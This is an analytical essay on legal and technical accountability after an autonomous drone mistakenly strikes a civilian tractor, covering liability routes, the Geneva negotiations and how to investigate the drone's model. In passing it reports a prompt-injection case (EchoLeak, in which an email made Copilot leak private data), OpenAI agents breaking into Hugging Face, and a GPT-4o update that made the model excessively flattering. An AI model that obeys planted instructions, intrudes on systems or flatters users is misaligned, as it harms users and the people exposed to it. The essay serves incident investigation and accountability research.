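To hold a state responsible, a claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke an international rule. Mako thinks it is difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable behaviour to a state. This seems to overstate the problem, since the army's own soldiers launched the drone and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

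Whether the state breached the law is a harder question. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians, but the officer believed the drone would attack launchers. Kwik and Van Engers hold that the law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith but made a reasonable mistake. On another view, a state can break this rule by striking a civilian it was not entitled to attack, even if its soldiers acted in good faith. The general law of state responsibility doesn't settle the matter, because whether a breach requires fault depends on the specific rule.

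If only unreasonable mistakes count, the family may still not need to know why the model erred. They could argue that the army had not tested the drone enough to trust it near farms. The main evidence would be the army's test records, which remain after the drone is destroyed.

States can avoid the question of who is accountable by paying compensation without admitting a breach. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal responsibility.

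An older case shows that a court can find a state responsible without knowing who caused the harm. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. The court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the waters. The case concerned a peacetime duty to warn, but the driver's family would be at a disadvantage similar to Britain's if the army held all the records.

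### Suing the manufacturer

A product liability claim usually requires proof that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. American courts sometimes let a claimant win without identifying the defect, if such accidents usually result from defects and the evidence rules out other causes. The driver's family could not rule out the officer, the technician or the enemy as the cause.

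An American court would probably dismiss their claim before considering any of this. Crootof notes that writers on the subject, including Human Rights Watch in *Mind the Gap* (2015), have focused on the practical obstacles to such lawsuits. The US government is immune from claims over the military's combatant activities in wartime. A contractor also has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In 1992, a federal appeals court rejected claims by families of some of the Vincennes victims against both the government and companies that had built Aegis.

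Claims brought in another country's courts may fail because courts usually cannot judge a foreign state's military acts. Mako adds that even if a case proceeds, the weapon's design and training data may be classified.

### Discipline and reform without a crime

An army can act on a lethal error even when courts cannot. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this administrative accountability. It includes internal inquiries, sanctions and changes to procedure, and it does not require criminal intent. An army could discipline the technician for the missed inspection and the officer for launching over farmland without deciding whether either of them caused the death. Dickinson acknowledges that this depends on officials' willingness to act. Even if they do, the driver's family may never learn that anyone was disciplined.

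The table compares the routes, including Crootof's proposal for compensation.

| Route | Who would answer | What someone has to prove | Is the cause of the error needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | officer or official | a serious violation, with intent or, on some views, recklessness | usually, to link the death to a risk the person knew about |
| Command responsibility | superior | a subordinate's crime, what the superior knew or should have known, and a failure to act | usually, to prove the subordinate's crime |
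| State responsibility | state | attribution and breach | not always; an honest mistake may be a defence |
| Product liability | manufacturer | a defect that caused the harm, and no immunity | usually |
| Administrative action | anyone in the organisation | a broken procedure or a need for reform | no |
| War torts (proposed) | state | that its weapon caused the harm, under strict liability | no |

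### Whether a responsibility gap exists

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. When a machine acts on rules it learned, and may keep changing them during use, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve blame for what it does.

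Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a death the weapon caused. The programmer may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do. The commander does not choose the weapon's targets. Blaming the machine achieves nothing because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

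His argument is strongest for a weapon whose actions nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It is weaker for the tractor strike, because someone could have asked what farmers carry on their trailers. Someone may be at fault even when the cause is unknown. The officer may have been entirely to blame even if no one can prove it, and better records could narrow that gap in the evidence.

Uncertainty can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites her finding that responsibility remained with pilots as automation took over more of the flying.

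After the Uber death in Tempe, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the woman in the driver's seat. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had made the design decisions that delayed the braking. The officer who launched the drone is just as exposed to blame, as the Patriot operators were in 2003.

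### War torts

Crootof accepts that often no one will be criminally liable when an autonomous weapon errs. Under the test in *War Torts*, the person who deploys the weapon is liable only if they intended civilian harm or foresaw that it was reasonably likely. Crootof opposes lowering the standard to negligence and instead proposes making states pay for "war torts", which she defined in 2016 as serious violations of the law of armed conflict that give rise to state responsibility.

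Crootof's model is the accident law that developed during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to harm. Unlike criminal law, which prohibits conduct, tort law can allow a useful but dangerous activity and make whoever engages in it pay for the injuries. Crootof argues for strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The army's state would pay even if the four possible causes of the tractor strike remained at 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent.

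Under the 2016 definition, the tractor strike is not, strictly speaking, a war tort if an honest mistake does not violate the law of armed conflict. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by extending the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians. States would then also owe compensation for the farmer who died beside a real launcher. This makes the proposal more consistent, but more expensive and harder to get states to accept.

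The precedents for international liability and reparations are discouraging. Crootof notes that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only from someone it has convicted. In its first reparations case, it awarded collective remedies, with no payments to individual victims.

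Compensation would also have to be large enough to influence an army. After the Kunduz attack, the US military gave $6,000 to the family of each person killed. For 42 deaths, that comes to about $250,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a gunship.

### Heller and Bo on human error

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that bias, fear and fatigue badly distort people's decisions in combat, so human soldiers should not be assumed to be a safe standard. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

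Heller also denies that unexplained errors create a special problem of accountability. As Bo describes his argument, a soldier is not criminally responsible if a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions without warning and kills civilians, or if he attacks a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank. Heller thinks an accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger than it already is.

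Bo replies that the existing gap is a poor standard because it is not inevitable. Armies and courts may be too ready to call a failure of the whole targeting process a mistake. She also questions whether anyone can compare the error rates, because reliable figures for human targeting errors are lacking. Opaque systems raise further legal problems, including who counts as carrying out an attack when a machine selects the target, and whether anyone can test causation. She expects prosecutions to depend increasingly on failures of supervision and the risks people could foresee.

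Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that human and machine errors are difficult to compare but points to psychological studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy. He answers the objection that machine errors are unpredictable by asking, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" This reply mainly concerns the number of errors, and he does not return to who should answer for them. Bo's point about the existing gap therefore stands, although she has not shown that autonomous weapons would widen it.

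*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* takes a third position. It argues for comparing the reliability of people using autonomous weapons with that of people using ordinary ones, rather than comparing a machine on its own with a person. For the drone, that would include errors by the officer who chooses where to launch it and the technician who cleans its lens.

### Whether fewer deaths make up for missing explanations

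People cannot always explain their own errors. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, a soldier who shot at a tractor might sincerely say he fired because of the pipes, even if fear had influenced him more.

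This weakens the idea that replacing soldiers with machines means giving up reliable explanations. Investigators can question a soldier and compare his account with other evidence, but they can't put him back in the same moment without the pipes to see what he would do. If they have kept the model and the picture, they can remove the pipes from the picture and run the model again.

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 3 of every 10,000 engagements and a drone does so in 1. Over 100,000 engagements, the soldiers would kill 30 people by mistake and the drone 10. A diagnosis that halved the drone's errors would save five lives, while going back to soldiers would lead to 20 more deaths. These figures would make it hard to justify rejecting the drone just because nobody could explain its errors.

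However, the figures are averages, and every copy of the drone has the same flaw. At harvest, tractors with pipes might account for one engagement in 20 instead of one in 1,000. If the drone still struck one in ten of them, this flaw alone would cause 50 errors per 10,000 engagements. That is more than 16 times the soldiers' rate, if soldiers do not make the same mistake.

Heller could answer that the army should then ground the drone at harvest, because his test applies separately to each combat situation and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. But an army that has not diagnosed the error would not know that harvest is a different situation, so it needs some diagnosis to apply the test, at least where conditions change quickly.

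Explanations also matter for deterrence. If an army escapes liability whenever the cause of an error is unknown, it has less reason to fit a recorder or keep the old model. Strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing, since the army pays whether or not the cause is found, and finding it may prevent another payment.

A lower death rate also doesn't settle what the army owes this driver's family. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opacity undermines victims' right to a remedy because they may not learn who was responsible or how the decision to kill came about. Saving 20 other people does not compensate the family or acknowledge that the driver was a civilian. The army could do both without knowing the cause, and it could tell the family what it had been unable to find out. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life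 with LAWS in War* defends a related idea, imputed accountability, for cases in which a forensic inquiry cannot reliably identify who was responsible. It starts from the premise that people should be able to demand that other people answer for killings.

### Accountability for fielding the weapon

The army can identify who approved the drone even if it never learns why the drone struck the tractor. It can ask those officials whether they required the drone to transmit its pictures before impact, whether they kept a copy of the model and its training set, and what they expected to do after an unexplained death. The officials made these decisions before the strike, and the answers should be in documents and people's memories.

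If an official left out the transmitter to save money, it would be unfair to punish her for the driver's death, because the drone might have struck the tractor anyway. But the army can hold her to account for making it impossible to find the cause. If the same fault kills a second driver, she is more responsible, because a recording of the first strike might have led to a repair.

Kwik and Van Engers argue that using a fully opaque weapon may itself break the law. Officials have to check that the weapon can distinguish civilians from military targets, commanders have to anticipate its effects, and the army has to correct the causes of violations. Opacity obstructs all of these duties. They acknowledge that no treaty expressly bans opaque models, that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful, and that a more accurate model might save more lives.

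The philosopher Nathan Wood is more sceptical about the value of explanations in war. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that the problem does not arise for many military systems, because they contain no AI or only simple AI. He thinks explanations of opaque systems are useful mainly to designers and people looking for faults. In his view, commanders gain more from training and experience with a weapon than from an explanation, which may lead them to trust the weapon too much.

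Wood argues persuasively that an officer launching a drone needs to know where it works and has no time to study its calculations. But explanations still have an important use after an error, when engineers look for faults. Engineers may also be able to diagnose an opaque model by replaying its inputs, so a drone with an opaque model and a surviving last picture could be easier to diagnose than one with an interpretable model whose last picture was destroyed. A legal rule that required interpretable models but not saved inputs would overlook this.

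Drake proposes weighing a weapon's military value against the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for its errors, much as the law requires weighing military advantage against expected civilian harm. If nobody can say at what point the loss of accountability becomes too great, she would ban further work on such weapons until someone can. But military value and accountability have no common unit, and a strict ban could exclude a weapon that kills fewer civilians. A narrower condition would be easier to apply. Before approving the drone, officials would have to show how investigators could reconstruct a wrongful strike, and the state would agree to pay for any wrongful strike that investigators could not explain.

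## How a post-incident investigation could be carried out

If officials had to show in advance how investigators could reconstruct a wrongful strike, they would need a procedure, a recorder in the drone, and someone with access to both the evidence and the model. International law already requires armies to investigate some strikes, but it gives little guidance on how to examine a learned model.

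### Existing duties to investigate

Under customary law, a state must investigate war crimes that its forces may have committed. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law, published *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. They advise commanders to record operations, secure evidence at the scene if possible, and report incidents to their superiors. Someone then assesses whether a violation may have occurred. A possible war crime calls for a criminal investigation. Other violations and faulty procedures can be dealt with in an administrative investigation.

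After the tractor strike, the reviewer making that first assessment might decide within a day that the officer made an honest mistake, and close the case before anyone looked at the model. The same fault would then remain in every other drone. To avoid this, an army could start a technical investigation whenever a drone hits something outside its target profile, whether or not anyone suspects a violation.

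The US military keeps safety investigations separate from legal ones. A safety investigation is meant only to prevent another accident, and its investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline and claims. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements about a crash from manufacturers whom the injured pilot was suing.

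This arrangement suits the tractor strike fairly well. The technician may be willing to admit that she skipped the lens inspection only if the admission cannot end her career. Both teams could use the drone's picture, log and model, because these are physical facts and not confidential statements. But contractors can also be promised confidentiality, so if an engineer tells the safety team that the training set had hardly any farm vehicles, the legal team may have to discover this for itself. A wrongful strike on a foreign civilian usually leads to an assessment of civilian harm, so the army would have to decide beforehand that such a strike needs a safety investigation too.

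National rules on autonomous weapons mostly concern what happens before a strike. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. It also requires realistic testing, retesting after significant changes, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI and directs project teams to manage its risks throughout a system's life. Neither specifies what a drone must record in its last seconds or how to diagnose a model's error.

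### What states agreed in Geneva

States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts worked from a draft that its chair revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and respond to incidents that may involve violations of the law of armed conflict. It also said that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

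By July 2026 the draft called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This requirement would have been more useful to an engineer, and the ICRC urged states to keep it.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that delegates disagreed about both provisions in the final week of talks. Ukraine said the duty to investigate was already customary law. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left room for outside investigators, while Mozambique wanted each state to decide how its own mechanism would work. Britain said traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs.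 It considered this close to explainability and suggested using only the word "explainability".

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed all four terms and references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, the chair told delegates that the report still includes measures on responsibility and accountability. It also requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He did not mention investigations or records in his summary.

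Understanding a weapon's anticipated effects helps an officer decide where to launch it, but an investigator needs records of what the weapon did. With them, she can replay an error even if nobody can explain the model that made it, so losing "traceability" probably matters more to her than losing "explainability". Britain's proposal to keep only explainability would have dropped traceability, the requirement that armies can already meet.

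In November, the treaty's members responded to the report by giving the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, but they did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating such rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The group could also restore traceability or propose a minimum record for every strike. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block either step.

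### Stopping the other drones and saving the evidence

The army would first have to pause every drone running the same model. It would need a register showing which model version each drone runs, including drones sold or lent to allies. An incomplete register would leave some faulty drones flying.

The number of lives a pause could save depends on how often the army uses the drone. If the drone makes one error in 10,000 engagements, a ten-day pause by an army with 1,000 engagements a year would prevent about 0.003 wrongful strikes on average. The same pause by an army with a million engagements a year would prevent nearly three. If the harvest has begun and the flaw now causes 50 errors per 10,000 engagements, the pause would prevent about 0.14 and 137 wrongful strikes, respectively. A smaller army facing an attack might reasonably suspend flights only over farmland.

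Pausing the drones also stops anyone from updating them and overwriting the version that erred. Investigators then copy the model, the software that prepares pictures for it, the target profile and the mission settings. They also collect maintenance records, orders, weather data and everything the drone transmitted. To show later that nobody has altered a file, they calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. If a drone kept learning in flight, the model they copied would no longer be the version that erred. The December 2025 draft would have helped by calling on states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

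Routine deletion also destroys evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing complete activity logs for an initial period and keeping them longer when an incident merits investigation. It cites Anthropic's practice of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when the company detects a violation of its rules. Thirty days would be too short in a war, because the Pentagon took about a year to acknowledge the civilian death in al-Qaim.

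### Listing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues developed a framework for programs that use language models to carry out tasks, but most of it can apply to the drone. They drew on aviation, where investigators classify human error at levels ranging from an unsafe act to the practices of the organisation. Their framework divides the causes of an incident into system factors, which come from development; contextual factors, which come from the situation; and "cognitive errors", which are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term "cognitive errors" does not imply that the program thinks like a person.

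| Category | Possible cause of the tractor strike | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | few farm vehicles in the training pictures | training set and record of changes |
| Contextual factor | dusty lens, low sun or an enemy panel | last pictures, maintenance record and wreckage |
| Observation | the model does not register the tractor's cab | replay with the cab enlarged or moved |
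| Understanding | the model labels the load as launch tubes | replay with the pipes removed |
| Decision-making | the final check lets the attack proceed | log of scores and thresholds |
| Action | the drone steers towards the wrong vehicle | steering commands and flight path |

Several rows can apply to the same strike, so investigators don't have to choose one. The table lists places to look and repairs to consider.

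Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but did not test whether it helps investigators find more causes. Their case study illustrates how missing records can leave a failure unexplained. In an attack called EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway.

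### Rebuilding the timeline

Investigators next put every event in order: the launch, the first picture of the tractor, each label, the final check and the impact. They need the drone's log, the ground station's records and, if possible, satellite pictures and witness accounts.

The drone's clock and the ground station's clock may disagree, but investigators can correct for this if both systems recorded the same event, such as the launch. Suppose the ground station's time for the launch is three seconds later than the drone's, so its clock is three seconds ahead. If the ground station received the "launcher" label at 14:03:10, the label came at 14:03:07 by the drone's clock, two seconds before the final check that the drone logged at 14:03:09. Without the correction, the drone would seem to have committed to the attack before it had labelled the tractor, which would point to a software fault.

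Investigators may not need to examine the model by replaying pictures if the timeline shows that the drone received the wrong target profile before take-off, or that an operator took control in the last minute. Before showing the officer the drone's pictures, they should also establish what he knew at launch, because after seeing the pipes he may sincerely remember having worried about them even if he had not.

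### Replaying the error and changing the picture

For a replay, investigators need the exact picture the model received. Software crops, brightens and shrinks the camera's raw data before it reaches the model, so a picture saved before those steps are finished may lead to a different label. If the model combines several pictures, investigators also need the earlier ones. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators may need the same version of the model and the same runtime environment, meaning the surrounding software and settings.

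Investigators begin by running the saved picture through the model again, unchanged. If the drone logged a launcher score of 0.97, the replay should give the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between computer chips. Running the model on a surviving drone's computer avoids most of those differences. If the replay gives 0.30, either something is missing, such as an earlier picture, or the drone's memory was faulty. If investigators edited the picture before resolving the mismatch, they would be studying a calculation that the drone never made.

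Once the replay matches, investigators change one feature at a time, and then combinations of features, using the replacement objects and new photographs described earlier for the pipes and the soil. An investigator who already thinks the pipes caused the error may keep editing until the launcher label disappears. To guard against this, the team can write down what each explanation predicts before running a test, and keep the results of every edit, including those that changed nothing.

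### Searching for similar failures

If removing the pipes lowers the score, investigators know what affected this output, but not how far the danger extends. They can run the model on archived pictures of other harmless vehicles and on inputs like those testers use to provoke failures. The archive must include pictures of vehicles that the drones did not attack.

Investigators should also re-examine strikes that the army counted as successes. Suppose the drones have destroyed 300 supposed launchers. Investigators edit any long load out of the pictures and run the model on them again, and in 12 cases it no longer labels the vehicle a launcher. Some of those 12 may still have been real launchers, since a model can be right for a poor reason. Satellite pictures or wreckage might show that others were farm vehicles. If so, the army would have found earlier victims and learned that its error rate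 was higher than it thought.

This search fails if the army kept no pictures of its successful strikes. It is also uncomfortable for the officers who reported 300 destroyed launchers, because they may have to supply evidence that some of those reports were wrong. Someone outside their unit should choose which strikes to check.

### Tracing the training data

To find out how the fault arose, investigators need the training pictures, their labels, the instructions given to the labellers and a record of each change to the model. A contractor may own the pictures, have licensed them from another company or have deleted them. If the model learned from another model's labels, investigators need that model as well.

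Investigators can misread the record of changes if they consider each change separately. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem.

Training a small vision model takes little enough compute that investigators can test combinations of changes. If the drone's last update contained five changes, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to include or omit them, and training each version ten times with different random numbers would take 320 runs. These runs could show, for example, that the tractor error became common only when the engineers both added winter pictures and shrank the model, which testing each change alone would have missed. With 20 changes there would be over a million combinations, so developers make later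 diagnosis easier by keeping updates small.

### Ruling out tampering

Investigators need to look for enemy interference early because the evidence may be lying exposed at the scene. An enemy could have put a patterned panel on the trailer, altered the drone's software or added misleading pictures to the training set. Investigators look for the panel in the drone's last picture and in photographs of the wreckage. To detect altered software, they compare the hash of the model in the surviving drones with that of the version the army approved.

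A matching hash does not rule out misleading training pictures, because the model would have learned from them before it was approved. Investigators would have to trace who supplied the suspect pictures and retrain the model without them. Failing to find a panel also proves little, since someone may have removed it.

The army also has a motive to blame the enemy. Failing to find another cause should not count as evidence of tampering. If investigators blame a panel, they should be able to point to it in the picture and show that the launcher score falls when they remove it.

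### Testing the repair

Engineers who know the cause can check a repair on about 30 pictures of the difficult case that they did not use in the repair, then run the much longer test for new faults. The investigators can set these pictures aside before the engineers start. Otherwise, the engineers might easily retrain the model on every available picture of tractors with pipes and then test it on the same ones.

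Repairing the model also changes the weapon. The December 2025 draft said states should review the legality of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. Sensible reviewers would ask for the original tractor picture, the new test results and a list of the vehicles that the old model handled correctly but the new one does not.

### Recording how sure the investigators are

An investigation can end with a cause that is certain, probable or only possible, and later readers need to know which. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a simple model in its labels for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Each label is marked "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than average, and is linked to supporting passages and a written reason.

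In the first 41 incidents, 49 percent of the labels were "known". That figure includes labels for what each system was meant to do, which is nearly always clear. If all of those were known, only about 39 percent of the labels for technology and technical causes were. Even expert annotators, working as outsiders from news reports, therefore had to guess more often than not. They assigned an average of almost four technical causes to each incident.

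Two labels for causes may be too few when investigating a lethal strike, because "potential" could describe both a cause with a 90 percent probability and one with a 30 percent probability. Investigators could give a probability range for each cause and state which fact would change that range most.

They should also reserve some probability for causes nobody has thought of. In the earlier example with no surviving picture, three known failure modes had chances of 48, 24 and 8 percent, and undiscovered modes had 20 percent. Suppose the first mode occurs only when the sun is low, and a log shows that the strike happened at noon. This rules out the first mode. If a noon strike is equally likely under each of the remaining modes, the second mode's chance rises to 46 percent, the third's rises to 15 percent, and the chance of an undiscovered mode nearly doubles to 38 percent.

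An army can test whether its investigators are as accurate as they think they are. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, and colleagues have proposed staging mock accidents with robots to develop methods of investigation. For the drone, engineers could plant a known fault in a model, let it strike a dummy tractor on a test range and give the remains to a team that has not been told what the fault is. If the team says it is "90 percent sure" in each of ten trials but is wrong in four, the army should not trust the same claim after a real death.

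### What a recorder has to store

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, called more broadly for audit trails covering how people develop and use an AI system and how it operates.

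For the drone, the recorder would need at least:

- the pictures in the form in which the model received them, with the time and the drone's position;
- every label and score, including those for vehicles it left alone;
- the hash of the model, the target profile and the settings;
- the result of the final check and the steering commands;
- any message from an operator, and any fault in the camera or computer.

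Recovering the pictures from a drone would be harder than storing them. If each picture takes up one megabyte and the model labels ten a second, a half-hour flight would produce 18,000 pictures, or 18 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A standard aircraft recorder can survive an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, but it weighs several kilograms, and nobody builds one to survive a warhead exploding beside it. The F/A-18 has a recorder that separates from the aircraft in a crash. A drone could drop a smaller one before impact, but it would land behind the enemy's front line.

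The drone could transmit its last pictures instead. Over a radio link carrying one megabit a second, an uncompressed picture takes eight seconds to send. If only two seconds pass between the label and the final check, the drone can send a quarter of a picture. Compressing the picture to a tenth of its size reduces the time to 0.8 seconds, but the lost detail may change the label when investigators run the model on it again. Engineers could avoid this by having the drone's model label the compressed picture. The drone would then transmit exactly what its model had used, but the model would be somewhat less accurate.

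Radio silence is a more serious obstacle. An army may want an autonomous weapon because the enemy jams its links, and a transmission can reveal where the drone is. The drone could send its data to a second drone flying behind it, or wait to transmit until the last second, when concealment matters less. Neither method works reliably under heavy jamming. The army would have to count the strikes that leave no picture and consider that number when deciding whether to keep using the drone.

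An enemy who finds a recorder or an unexploded drone may learn what the drone looks for. Public-key encryption can protect the stored pictures, because the drone holds only the key that locks them, while the key that opens them stays at home. But in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators could examine the drone's target list because its makers had not encrypted it. If they had, the victims' side would have depended on Russia for an explanation. The December 2025 draft listed self-destruct mechanisms among the measures that could keep a weapon under control, but these could also destroy the evidence of an error.

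Contracts can hinder an investigation as much as explosions that destroy evidence. Before joining the September consensus, Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An army that buys a drone abroad may therefore own the weapon without any right to the material it needs to diagnose an error. It can insist on that right before it pays, when the seller has a reason to agree, but the seller has a reason to refuse once someone has died.

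### Who should investigate

Engineers at the manufacturer understand the model best, but they may have caused the fault. The army controls the evidence and may also be at fault. Ezell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI companies, which may not use the best methods of analysis and have little incentive to publish what they find.

Civil aviation gives accident investigations to a separate body. Under international rules, an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can all take part. In the United States, a claimant cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. The international rules do not cover military aircraft. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch is independent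 of the units it investigates but belongs to the defence ministry.

A civilian body can investigate a military weapon, as the Dutch Safety Board did after a mortar shell exploded during an exercise in Mali in 2016 and killed two Dutch soldiers. The board found that the defence ministry had bought the shells without adequately checking their safety. After it published its findings in 2017, the defence minister and the chief of the armed forces resigned. The case is encouraging evidence that such a body can reach unwelcome conclusions, but the victims were Dutch soldiers and the accident happened at a site Dutch forces controlled. A farmer killed by a drone behind enemy lines has no comparable support in the country that launched it.

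Outsiders can also investigate learned models when the developer gives them good records. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood published reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face the month before. METR used a large store of the agents' messages to describe how they had worked together, but it could say only what their motive seemed to be.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing findings about a weapon than about a passenger aircraft. If investigators announce that the drone classifies parallel pipes as a launcher, the enemy can put pipes on old trailers to waste the army's drones, and may also learn how to disguise a real launcher. But farmers would want this information, and so would every other army with the same drone. Computer-security researchers face a similar conflict, and often give a company a fixed period,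 commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. An investigating body could privately warn other users at once and publish the cause after the repair. If the army cannot repair the drone, it would have to stop using it over farmland or explain why it is keeping a known danger secret from the people exposed to it.

Independent investigators may not need a copy of the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access, either on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. In the tractor case, outsiders could choose the edits, and the army could run them and share only the scores. The outsiders would need to confirm that the army was using the right version. If the drone had transmitted the model's hash at launch, an inspector could compare it with the hash of the file on the army's computer. The army could limit the number of queries, because someone with unlimited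 queries could use them to design a decoy.

A national body outside the military chain of command could probably investigate best, with security-cleared engineers and a legal right to the logs, the model and the training data. It would publish its conclusions and how confident it was in them, and keep technical details secret only while releasing them would be dangerous. An enemy government would have little reason to trust this body, and would find a replay of the incident in front of a neutral inspector more convincing than another official summary, but no army appears to have offered such a replay.

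### When no cause is found

Some investigations will fail, usually because the last picture is missing. The army can then restrict the drone, withdraw it, or keep using it and accept a stated risk.

Restrictions work best when investigators have narrowed down the possible causes. In November 2023 a US Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. The military grounded the whole fleet. It allowed flights again in March 2024, when officials said they knew which part had failed but not why. For a time, crews had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield so that they had somewhere to land at the first sign of trouble, whatever had weakened the part.

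Suppose investigators of the tractor strike think there is a 50 percent chance that the pipes caused it, a 30 percent chance that the soil did and a 20 percent chance that the cause was something unknown. A ban on flying over farmland might prevent 90 percent of future errors if the cause was the pipes, all of them if it was the soil and half if it was something else. On average, it would prevent 85 percent (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10). A ban on flying over ploughed soil alone would prevent far fewer, because tractors also carry pipes along roads. The wider ban is less targeted, but it makes sense while the cause is uncertain.

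Some restrictions would not prevent this kind of error. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, because a bus that once carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. The rule addresses that danger, but it would not have saved the tractor driver. The drone's target profile was already a rocket launcher, and the model misidentified the tractor as one.

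Another option is to require a person to approve each target, if the radio link allows it. Engineers could then study the operators' vetoes, though operators may also mistake pipes for launch tubes.

Withdrawing the drone is the safest choice when the army cannot say where the danger lies or when a second unexplained error soon follows the first, unless the soldiers or artillery replacing it would kill more civilians.

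An army that accepts the risk should quantify it. If it still estimates one error in 10,000 engagements and plans 5,000 more, it has a 39 percent chance of at least one more wrongful strike. Whoever approves those engagements should sign the decision, state what the drone is expected to achieve and set a condition for stopping, such as another error within the next 500 engagements. The chance of that is less than 5 percent at the estimated rate, so if it happens, the estimate was probably too low, and the army should suspend the drone without waiting for a diagnosis.
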